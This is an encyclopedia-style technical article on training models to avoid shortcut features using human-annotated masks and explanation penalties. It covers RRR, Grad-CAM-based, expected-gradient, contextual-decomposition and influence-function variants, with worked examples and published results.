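# Constraining model attention with human feature annotations

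## Shortcuts, attributions and masks

Constraining model attention with human feature annotations is a way of training machine-learning models. People mark the parts of the training examples that should not affect the answer, such as a coloured patch beside a mole, and the training procedure discourages the model from relying on them. The method is meant for models that reach high accuracy by exploiting a coincidence in their training data and fail once the coincidence no longer holds.

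*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks did best by a wide margin, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A less accurate system, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because patients with asthma usually went straight to the intensive care unit, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that followed the rule and sent asthmatics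 home would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing, and chose logistic regression for use on real patients. They could have dropped the asthma column from the data, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns that nobody could see. Logistic regression had learned the asthma rule too, but it is a weighted sum of features, so a person could find the weight and change it. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible but still readable model to records of 14,199 patients, asthma again appeared to protect patients. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same cause.

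Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the case to argue for training a model's explanations along with its answers. (They give the outcome as readmission to hospital. In the original it was death.)

### Why validation data miss a shortcut

A shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A core feature is related to the label in the way people intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on them did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because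 it had learned to use location instead of shape, which a person would have used.

Developers normally check a model on validation data, examples that they hold back from training but draw from the same source. However large the validation set, this check cannot show whether the star-and-moon network uses location or shape, because both rules give the same answer on every picture the source produces. Only a picture on which the rules give different answers, such as a star in the moon's corner, can distinguish them, and the source never produces one. Real shortcuts almost always fail on a few examples, but these are about as rare in the validation data as in the training data, so the failures barely lower the average score.

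The worse of two models can even have the higher held-out accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The word "Posting", a leftover from message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, where chance is 50%. A second version, trained after people had removed many such words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

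One problem is that ordinary training data contain questions and answers but no reasons. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a parable about a father who stands on a motorway bridge with his son and calls out whenever a sports car passes. When an old red Beetle passes, the boy calls it a sports car because he thinks sports cars are red. One sentence of explanation would have corrected him. To correct a model in the same way, a person needs to be able to see which features it relies on and have a way to object.

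### Attributions and explainers

An attribution is a score for each input feature, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to a prediction. An explainer is a method that computes these scores. Dozens of explainers exist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the main families in one notation. Five explainers matter most here.

The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature, $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. For an image, it measures how much the output changes when a single pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel, so the explainer takes very little compute. Its weakness is that it only reflects the model's behaviour in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives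 a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it produced the whole output.

Integrated gradients are their repair. The user picks a neutral baseline $x'$, for images usually a black picture, and the explainer adds up the gradients along the straight line from baseline to input:

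$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For a photograph with a black baseline, integrated gradients brightens the image from black in steps and measures which pixels affect the output at each step. In the one-feature example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one.

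Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of numbers ("feature maps") that each respond to some visual pattern. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the last such layer and weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. It then adds the weighted maps and discards the negative values, which gives a blurry heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used in the paper. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heat map highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for the class "boxer".

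LIME, the explainer of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box. It divides the input into pieces (words, or patches of similar pixels) and records the model's output for thousands of versions with random subsets of the pieces switched off. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes, which is too slow for repeated use on every training image.

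Occlusion is the simplest of the five. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across a picture and observed how the classifier's output changed. If the output drops sharply when the square covers a dog's face, the face mattered. The attribution of a patch is the output on the whole picture minus the output with the patch covered.

Attributions can reveal shortcuts that people would otherwise miss. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations, that number rose to 25, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. Selvaraju and colleagues studied a less contrived case,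 a model for telling doctors from nurses that did well on validation images from a search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Retraining on the same number of images with a better gender balance raised accuracy to 90%. However, explanation methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction, and researchers dispute how faithful any of them is to the model.

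### Two meanings of attention

In "constraining model attention", attention means the features a model relies on, so that changing them would change its prediction. The word also has a technical meaning in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention weights are numbers that set how much information from each word the network mixes into its representation of another word at a given layer.

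Reading these weights as attributions requires caution. Sarpong and Commey summarise work in which researchers found quite different sets of attention weights that lead to identical or nearly identical predictions, so the output does not determine the weights. More simply, a later layer can discard information from a word that an earlier layer weighted heavily. Some researchers still defend the weights as one plausible explanation among several, though people who present a picture of the weights usually want to claim more than that.

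### Masks

A mask is a person's annotation of one example that labels each input feature 1 if it is irrelevant (a "marked" feature) and 0 otherwise. In a table of patients, every patient's mask might have a 1 for the asthma column. For images, the marked features usually differ from picture to picture. Ross and colleagues made a dataset called Decoy MNIST by adding a grey swatch, 4 by 4 pixels, to a random corner of each training picture of a handwritten digit. Each picture's mask has ones on the swatch's 16 pixels and zeros on the other 768. A zero doesn't constrain the model, so an example that nobody has annotated gets a mask of zeros. Some methods reverse the convention and use 1 for relevant features.

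Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that a wrong reason is often easier to state than a right one, which favours marking the irrelevant part of an input. They also point out that the relevant part of an image tends to be much smaller than the rest. Arguably, a better reason is that marking irrelevant features requires less knowledge. Marking everything relevant requires a full account of the evidence, which even an expert may be unable to give, while ruling out a coloured patch requires knowing only that such patches are irrelevant. Ross and colleagues add that nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be, and for an easy example it should often be small, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero.

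People seem to find the job manageable. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to pick words to delete after seeing the newsgroup classifier's explanations. With the better of two methods for choosing which posts to show, the workers removed about 200 words over three rounds. At least half of the workers agreed on 174 of these words, and all of them agreed on 68. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and the retrained classifiers did better on the outside web pages. The experiment didn't ask workers to mark relevant words, so it is evidence that people agree on which words are irrelevant, but not that relevant words are harder to identify.

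A mask also can't specify the direction in which a feature should affect a prediction. Asthma raises the risk of dying from pneumonia, but in the data it appears to lower it. The readable model of Caruana and colleagues allowed two repairs, setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. A mask can specify only the first.

RRR ("right for the right reasons") combines two older ideas by penalising input gradients on marked features only. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that penalising the size of input gradients everywhere can improve generalisation. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues trained text classifiers with annotator rationales, passages that people highlight as their reasons for a label. Ross and colleagues cite both as forerunners of RRR.

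### Measuring success

The most direct test is accuracy on data where the shortcut is broken. In Decoy MNIST, the shade of the swatch depends on the digit during training (255 − 25*y* for digit *y*, so every 7 has shade 80) and is random at test time. Ross and colleagues found that an ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. Without swatches, the same network reached 98% and 96%. However, someone has to know about the shortcut to break it. Friedrich and colleagues warn that a second, unnoticed shortcut will also be present in the test data and keep the score high.

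Worst-group accuracy can be measured on an ordinary test set if the examples are labelled for the shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide the examples into groups by label and shortcut and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to predict hair colour and the shortcut was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

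The measure is still in common use, but the score depends on which examples are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group at test time, for instance by shifting the mix of bird species. The score of one competing method, which had been slightly higher than that of the paper's own method on the original data, then fell by about 34.7%.

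Other measures evaluate the explanation instead of the prediction. The overlap between attribution and mask can be measured as the share of attribution inside a box that people drew around the object, or by whether the point of highest attribution lands on the object (the "pointing game"). Sundararajan and colleagues note, however, that context can be legitimate evidence. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, the attribution also falls on the leaf, which is not obviously a mistake.

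The wrong-reason score turns this around and asks how strongly the attribution falls on the known shortcut region. Friedrich and colleagues scale the attributions to lie between 0 and 1, call a pixel active if it exceeds a threshold (such as the average over the test set), and compute

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{\text{number of active marked pixels}}{\text{number of marked pixels}}$$

If 4 of the 16 swatch pixels are active, the score is 25%. The score depends heavily on the explainer. Ordinary networks on Decoy MNIST, with no correction, averaged 23.1% with input gradients, 38.7% with Grad-CAM and 59.8% with LIME. The score is also a poor measure of a method that trains on the same attributions, because the training lowers it directly. Even a score of zero rules out only the marked shortcut, and the model may have switched to another that nobody marked.

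## Penalizing input gradients on marked features

At every training step, RRR computes the input gradients and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the gradients on the features marked by the mask. Ross and colleagues argue that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanation to match what people know should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. Input gradients are certainly faithful for very small changes to the input, because that is what a derivative measures. Whether they are faithful for larger changes depends on the model.

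### The loss, term by term

Take $N$ training examples with $D$ features and $K$ classes. The model, with weights $\theta$, gives example $n$ the probability $p_{nk}$ of belonging to class $k$. Write $c_n$ for the example's correct class, $m_{nd}$ for its mask and $s_n = \sum_k \log p_{nk}$ for the sum of its log probabilities. RRR minimises

$$L = \sum_n\Big[-\log p_{n c_n} + \lambda_1 \sum_d \Big(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2\Big] + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

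The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and 0.69 when it is 0.5.

The second term, the explanation penalty, adds up the logarithms of the class probabilities, differentiates the sum with respect to a feature, multiplies by the mask so that only marked features count, and squares the result. Unannotated examples add nothing to this term, so they can share a training set with annotated ones. If every mask is all ones, the penalty is nearly the same as the older method of Drucker and Le Cun. Ross later tried a version of this uniform penalty as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. The penalty made networks harder to fool with examples built against other networks.

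The third term is weight decay, which discourages large weights and so makes the model's output change more smoothly. Ross and colleagues used very little of it ($\lambda_2 = 0.0001$). Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that RRR needs a lot, because the penalty controls the gradient only at the training examples and a model that isn't smooth can still respond to the marked feature elsewhere. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, add that heavy weight decay shrinks all weights, including those on core features. The original experiments succeeded without heavy weight decay, so how much RRR needs probably depends on how hard the shortcut is to suppress.

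Training on this loss is slower than ordinary training because the penalty contains a derivative, which the optimiser has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, estimate that even the simplest penalty of this kind more than doubles the memory needed for a given network and batch. Retraining only the last layers of a network normally avoids computing gradients all the way back to the input, but the penalty requires them. Friedrich and colleagues timed 50 passes through Decoy MNIST at 492 seconds with RRR and 96 seconds without.

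Penalizing input gradients still takes much less compute than the alternatives of 2017. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds to explain one Decoy MNIST prediction with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with an input gradient. Explaining all 60,000 training pictures would therefore take about 26 hours with LIME and about 3 seconds with input gradients, and training repeats this computation on every pass.

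### A two-feature example

A logistic regression with two features shows what the penalty does. Suppose the weights are (1, 2), the second feature is marked, the input is (1, 1), and the correct class is positive. The weighted sum is $1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 1 = 3$, so the model gives the positive class a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-3}) \approx 0.953$. The cross-entropy is 0.049.

With two classes, the sum inside the penalty is $\log p + \log(1-p)$. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to feature $j$ is $w_j(1-p)$, and that of $\log(1-p)$ is $-w_j p$. Together they give

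$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = w_j(1-2p)$$

For the marked feature this is $2(1 - 1.905) = -1.81$, and its square is 3.28. Changing the weights to (3, 0) keeps the sum at 3, so the prediction and the cross-entropy stay the same, but the penalty falls to zero. Weight decay slightly favours the first model, which relies on the shortcut ($1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ against $3^2 = 9$). If the shortcut breaks and the second feature flips to −1, the first model's probability drops to 0.27, which is a wrong answer, while the second model's stays at 0.953.

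Because of the factor $1-2p$, the penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$ however large the marked weight is. A model with weights (−2, 2) gives $p = 0.5$ at the input (1, 1), so it incurs no penalty there, yet raising the marked feature from 1 to 2 lifts the probability to 0.88. With $K$ classes, the gradient in the penalty is $\sum_k (1-Kp_k)\nabla z_k$, where $z_k$ is the model's raw score for class $k$, and it is also zero when all classes are equally likely. Cross-entropy normally pushes a model away from such predictions, because an undecided two-class model has a loss of 0.69 on an example where a confident correct answer would have a loss of 0.049.

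Penalising the gradient of the probability itself has a worse blind spot, although it looks more natural. That gradient is $w_j\,p(1-p)$, which vanishes for confident predictions, the kind that cross-entropy rewards. In the example it is only 0.090, and its square is 0.008. Doubling both weights to (2, 4) doubles the marked feature's influence on the raw score, but the squared probability gradient *falls* to 0.0001 because $p$ rises to 0.998. Training could therefore lower this penalty by making the model's predictions more confident. The log version of the penalty rises with the same change, as it should, from 3.28 to 15.8.

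Ross and colleagues chose the log version because it worked best in practice. They also tried using only the log probability of the predicted class, which did about as well but was slightly less stable. They suspect this is because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary. The formula suggests another weakness, which is that the gradient of this log probability is small too when the prediction is confident ($w_j(1-p) = 0.095$ in the example). The sum over classes avoids this because it includes the unlikely class. As Ross notes, $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so that class's tiny probability produces a large gradient.

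Later papers often use a simpler formula under the same name, with the gradient of the model's output and no logarithm. Ghitu and colleagues do this, as does *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), which concerns systems that grade English learners' speech. The simpler formula is harmless if the output is an unbounded score. If the output is a probability, it flattens out as the model becomes confident, so the penalty has little effect on confident examples.

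### Why the penalty only shrinks gradients, and only softly

A loss could also reward large gradients on core features, but no single target size would fit every input, as the logistic example shows. With the good weights (3, 0), the gradient of the probability with respect to the core feature is 0.136 at the input (1, 1) but only 0.007 at the easier input (2, 1), even though the model uses the same correct rule for both. Gradients also have no upper limit, as Heo and colleagues point out, and training could increase the reward simply by scaling up the weights.

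The penalty is soft: it discourages the model from relying on marked features but doesn't forbid it. Ross and colleagues prefer this to deleting the marked features or imposing a hard constraint, because people's masks may be imprecise. They also want a separate mask for each example, since a feature can be irrelevant in one and matter in another. For instance, a pixel near the corner may belong to a swatch in one picture and to a digit in the next. Another option is to change the marked features at random and train the model to give the same answer, but then someone has to decide which changes are sensible for each kind of data.

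RRR needs masks only during training, whereas deleting the swatch from a new picture would require someone to find it first.

Because the penalty squares the gradient, halving a marked gradient cuts its penalty to a quarter, and further reductions lower the penalty by less and less. If the marked feature still helps predict the training labels, as a shortcut does by definition, the trained model will still rely on it to some extent. This limits the damage from a wrong mask, but it also means that a correct mask may not remove the shortcut completely.

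### Setting the penalty strength

The usual way to choose $\lambda_1$, training with several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy, picks the wrong model when the validation examples share the shortcut, because a model that gives up the shortcut is less accurate on them. On Decoy MNIST, a network that uses the swatches would score higher on a validation set that contains them, so this method would favour setting $\lambda_1$ to zero.

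Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the explanation penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal in size. On their test set with the shortcut broken, accuracy was highest when the two terms started out at similar magnitudes, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Far above that range, the network did no better than guessing, because a model that gives every class the same probability has zero explanation penalty, and at that strength the cross-entropy is too small to matter.

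They used $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most experiments, but that value doesn't carry over to other work. Friedrich and colleagues settled on 10 for Decoy MNIST and 100 for a version with pictures of clothing. The right value also depends on how pixels are scaled. Storing them as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes the same model's gradients 255 times smaller, which shrinks the squared penalty by a factor of about 65,000.

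The balance also shifts as a model learns. The logistic model above is already confident, with a cross-entropy of 0.049 and a squared gradient of 3.28, so the terms balance at a $\lambda_1$ of only 0.015. This matters when adding the penalty to a trained model. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a network normally for 50 passes and then switched RRR on, the penalty jumped and accuracy fell sharply before it recovered. They think more tuning would have avoided the drop.

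In published work, researchers often avoid the problem by tuning on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Friedrich and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, though they acknowledged that real datasets may not have such a test set. RRR was the most stable of their methods across that range, so choosing the value this way probably inflated its results only a little.

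On a harder version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues found the setting much touchier: accuracy was 64% at $\lambda_1 = 10$ but between 39% and 50% at the five other values they list. (Their main results give RRR 72.5%, a figure that appears nowhere in that list, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.)

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested RRR on three datasets, each with a known shortcut or a known choice between rules. They used a small network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units for all three.

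**Toy Color** consists of 5 by 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all match and the three pixels at the top middle all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule therefore gives perfect answers, and without masks the network learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. When the researchers put annotated examples into every minibatch (the small group of examples behind each training step), 50 were enough. This is probably because 50 annotated examples scattered among some 20,000 would leave more than half of the 256-example batches with none, and so with no penalty.

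The change was gradual. Over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of masks, the network used a mixture of both rules, so a correction may succeed only partly.

Both rules also work on the test pictures, so you can't tell from accuracy which one the network uses. The researchers instead looked at where the largest input gradients fell. This is weak evidence on its own, because the penalty directly reduces those gradients. They also penalised both regions at once, and accuracy fell to chance, as it should if the network could no longer use either rule. But they warn that this took such a strong penalty that the accuracy figure may be misleading.

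On the same dataset, masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. With every pixel except the corners marked, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners increased the data needed, lowering accuracy until the training set was large enough. The authors suggest that the remaining rule is harder to learn, because four corners can match in 4 ways while three pixels can differ in 24.

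**Iris-Cancer** combines two unrelated datasets. Each of its 100 rows joins four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements from a breast-tumour dataset, with each of two iris species paired with one tumour class. A network trained without marked columns averaged 92% accuracy on test rows over 350 random splits. Removing the iris measurements from the test rows lowered the average to 81%. A network trained with the iris columns marked had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them. This is better evidence than the Toy Color result because it measures predictions, not gradients. It is also an easy case because the marked columns are the same in every row, so dropping them from the table would have worked too.

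A user who relied on LIME would have missed the shortcut in this experiment. LIME identified only one important feature for these predictions, and it came from the tumour data, while input gradients identified the iris columns.

**Decoy MNIST** is the hardest of the three to fix by deletion, because the swatch moves from corner to corner and is still there at test time. Marking the swatch in every training picture raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the test with a small convolutional network, and RRR raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, equal to their result on pictures without swatches. On the clothing pictures, RRR raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% without swatches.

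These results show that the penalty can change which features a network uses enough to restore its accuracy. However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves or knew exactly where they were. On Decoy MNIST, the masks covered exactly the pixels of the swatches.

### Several datasets called Decoy MNIST

Decoy MNIST became a standard test, but the name now covers several tasks. Friedrich and colleagues kept the original design and changed only the network, which raised the uncorrected accuracy from 55% to 78.9%. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a swatch in all four corners, so the position no longer varies. Accuracy fell from 98.7% on clean digits to 72.5% with these decoys. Fine-tuning with annotations on just 189 training images brought it back to within 1.7 points of the clean accuracy.

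Heo and colleagues changed the task most. They found that all the methods did equally well on the earlier version, so they built one in which the decoy fills half of the picture and randomly swaps sides with the digit. At test time, the decoy always matches a digit other than the one shown, whereas a random shade sometimes matches the correct digit by chance. An ordinary network scored 15.1%, and one trained with RRR scored 72.5%.

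So 72.5% is the score of an uncorrected network on one version and of RRR on another. Comparing methods across papers is meaningless unless the decoy, network and test rule are the same. The harder version still adds to the original result by showing that RRR recovers much, but far from all, of the lost accuracy when the shortcut covers half of the input and every pixel of the shortcut gives away the label.

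### Limits the authors acknowledge

Ross and colleagues point out that input gradients are hard to read when a single feature, such as a pixel, means nothing to a person. The same is true of one number in a word vector, the list of numbers many language models use to represent a word. In such cases people may struggle to write a mask. Swatches are an exception because they form a visible block. Annotation also takes time, and sometimes nobody knows the right explanation or can express it as a mask. For those cases, Ross and colleagues propose generating masks automatically from the features that an earlier model relied on.

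Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that the gradient can be close to zero far from the decision boundary, even for a feature that matters, and they call input gradients "first-order explanations".

They nevertheless describe input gradients as necessarily faithful to the model, a claim Ghitu and colleagues would qualify. In networks trained without smoothing, an imperceptible change to the marked pixels can alter the gradient drastically, so a small gradient at the training example does not reliably indicate a small gradient nearby. The two positions are compatible because the gradient describes the model exactly at the point where RRR computes it, and RRR fails when the model behaves differently a short distance away.

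RRR also requires the shortcut to be an explicit input to the model, as *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* emphasises. An asthma column and the pixels of a coloured patch both meet that condition. Gender in the photographs of doctors and nurses doesn't, because no fixed set of pixels contains it. An annotator could mark faces and hair, but the network could still infer gender from whatever the mask left out.

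## Penalties built on other explanation methods

Later researchers kept the structure of RRR, a prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty on marked features, but changed the attribution method inside the penalty. The replacement has to be differentiable, because training uses the gradient of the penalty with respect to the model's weights. This excludes LIME, which fits a separate model to thousands of altered inputs. Several other explainers are differentiable and avoid some weakness of the input gradient, such as describing only the effect of very small input changes or treating pixels individually.

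### Grad-CAM

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, introduced RRR-G, which penalises Grad-CAM heat maps. If $G_{nd}$ is the heat map for example $n$, enlarged to the size of the picture and scaled to a fixed range, the penalty is

$$\sum_n\sum_d \big(m_{nd}\,G_{nd}\big)^2$$

Because of the scaling, a network can lower this penalty only by reducing the map's values in the marked region relative to the rest, not by shrinking the whole map.

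RRR-G also takes less compute than RRR, because Grad-CAM needs gradients only back to the last convolutional layer. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues found that it cut training time by about 40% compared with RRR. However, the heat map is blurry, and the method works only on convolutional networks. Grad-CAM also discards negative values, so a network could in principle avoid the penalty. It could use the grey swatch to rule out the nine wrong digits, and the heat map for the right digit would show nothing there.

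### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients still credit a feature after the output has flattened out, but they need too many gradient computations to repeat at every training step. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the sum along the path with random draws:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

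Here $x'$ is a random training example, used as the baseline, and $\alpha$ sets a random point on the line from $x'$ to $x$. In the earlier example, the function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the input is 2, and the baseline is fixed at 0. Half of the draws land on the slope and give 2 × 1 = 2, the other half land on the flat part and give 0, and the average is 1, the correct total. A single draw is a poor estimate, but training averages over many thousands of them. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough, which adds one gradient computation to each training step. Random baselines also avoid a problem with the black baseline, which always gives black pixels an attribution of zero.

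Their own experiments penalise attributions that break some general expectation, for instance that neighbouring pixels should matter about equally. None of them uses human masks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the pixel penalty more than doubled accuracy on very noisy pictures but cut accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty kept clean accuracy at 92.5% but gave only a modest gain under noise. In another experiment, a network predicted responses to cancer drugs from gene activity, and the penalty pushed related genes towards similar attributions. Predictions improved, while a control with a scrambled gene network gave no significant gain, so the biological knowledge seems to have mattered.

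For masks, Rieger and colleagues tested expected gradients on Decoy MNIST. Accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 99.0% for RRR and 60.1% with no penalty.

### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues built their own method, CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), on an explainer that scores a whole group of features at once. It splits the network's raw output into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else, and carries the two parts forward layer by layer. For a linear model the split is simple. In the two-feature logistic regression with weights (1, 2) and input (1, 1), the weighted sum of 3 splits into $\beta = 2$ for the marked feature and $\gamma = 1$ for the other. Nonlinear layers need special rules. The penalty is

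$$\sum_n\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{n,S}) - t_{n,S}\big\rVert_1$$

where $S$ runs over the annotated groups and $t$ is the target a person sets, usually zero. For the comparison with the target, CDEP first turns the scores into probabilities.

The target importance can also be nonzero. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to raise the importance of race and its interactions with other features on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly predicted would reoffend fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white ones. Hiding race from the model changed these figures much less, to 44% and 23%. Accuracy stayed about the same.

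Scoring groups also lets a penalty target some shortcuts that no mask can isolate. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted at test time. The same pixels carry both colour and shape, so a mask that excluded colour would also exclude shape. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contributions of single pixels, which show colour but not shape, and did not penalise larger groups. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. With RRR it stayed at 0.2%, and with expected gradients it reached 10%, which is chance, only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image. A network that classified by shape would score far above 31%, so the network trained with the single-pixel penalty probably still relied mostly on colour.

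The two teams disagree about which method needs less time and memory. Rieger and colleagues argue that CDEP needs less because it doesn't compute a gradient of a gradient, and they left expected gradients out of a test on skin photographs because they considered it too slow and too demanding of memory. Erion and colleagues reran that test with the published code and found that CDEP was slower and used more memory than either expected gradients or RRR when they trained the whole network. They attribute the reported advantage to frozen early layers, whose results CDEP could compute once and store. They accept that CDEP is probably more efficient when there are few groups to score, only the last layers need training, and someone has written rules for every layer type.

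Other measurements mostly support Erion and colleagues. In Rieger and colleagues' own tests on Decoy MNIST, a pass took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 17.8 with expected gradients and 11.2 with RRR, and CDEP used the most memory. Friedrich and colleagues, who had no stake in the dispute, found that CDEP was slightly faster than RRR (451 seconds against 492) but again used the most memory.

### Influence functions

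RBR ("right for better reasons"), from Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, brings in the training process. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example changed slightly. For an example with loss $\ell$ it is

$$H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\,\ell$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the push that the example gives to the weights, and $\nabla_x$ measures how that push changes with each input feature. $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights, which is far too large to invert at each step, so Shao and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. Summing over the weights leaves one number $I_{nd}$ per feature. The penalty multiplies it by the input gradient $g_{nd}$ from RRR:

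$$\sum_n\sum_d \big(m_{nd}\,I_{nd}\,g_{nd}\big)^2$$

The mask may also contain −1, which is meant to encourage use of a feature. But the formula as printed squares the mask, so −1 has the same effect as 1.

The product can shrink when the marked feature's influence grows. In the logistic regression with weights (1, 2), the penalty is 0.058. Doubling both weights doubles the marked feature's influence on the raw score, but the penalty falls to 0.005 because an example that the model classifies confidently has little effect on the weights. A penalty on the gradient of the probability has the same defect, which RRR avoids by using logarithms. This shrinkage may help explain why Friedrich and colleagues had to set $\lambda$ to 100,000 for RBR on Decoy MNIST, compared with 10 for RRR.

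Shao and colleagues report a small increase in run time, 9 minutes on Decoy MNIST against 7 for RRR, using a network with hidden layers of only 10 and 5 units. Friedrich and colleagues used a convolutional network and measured 1,009 seconds against 492. They also had to cap the penalty to keep training from collapsing.

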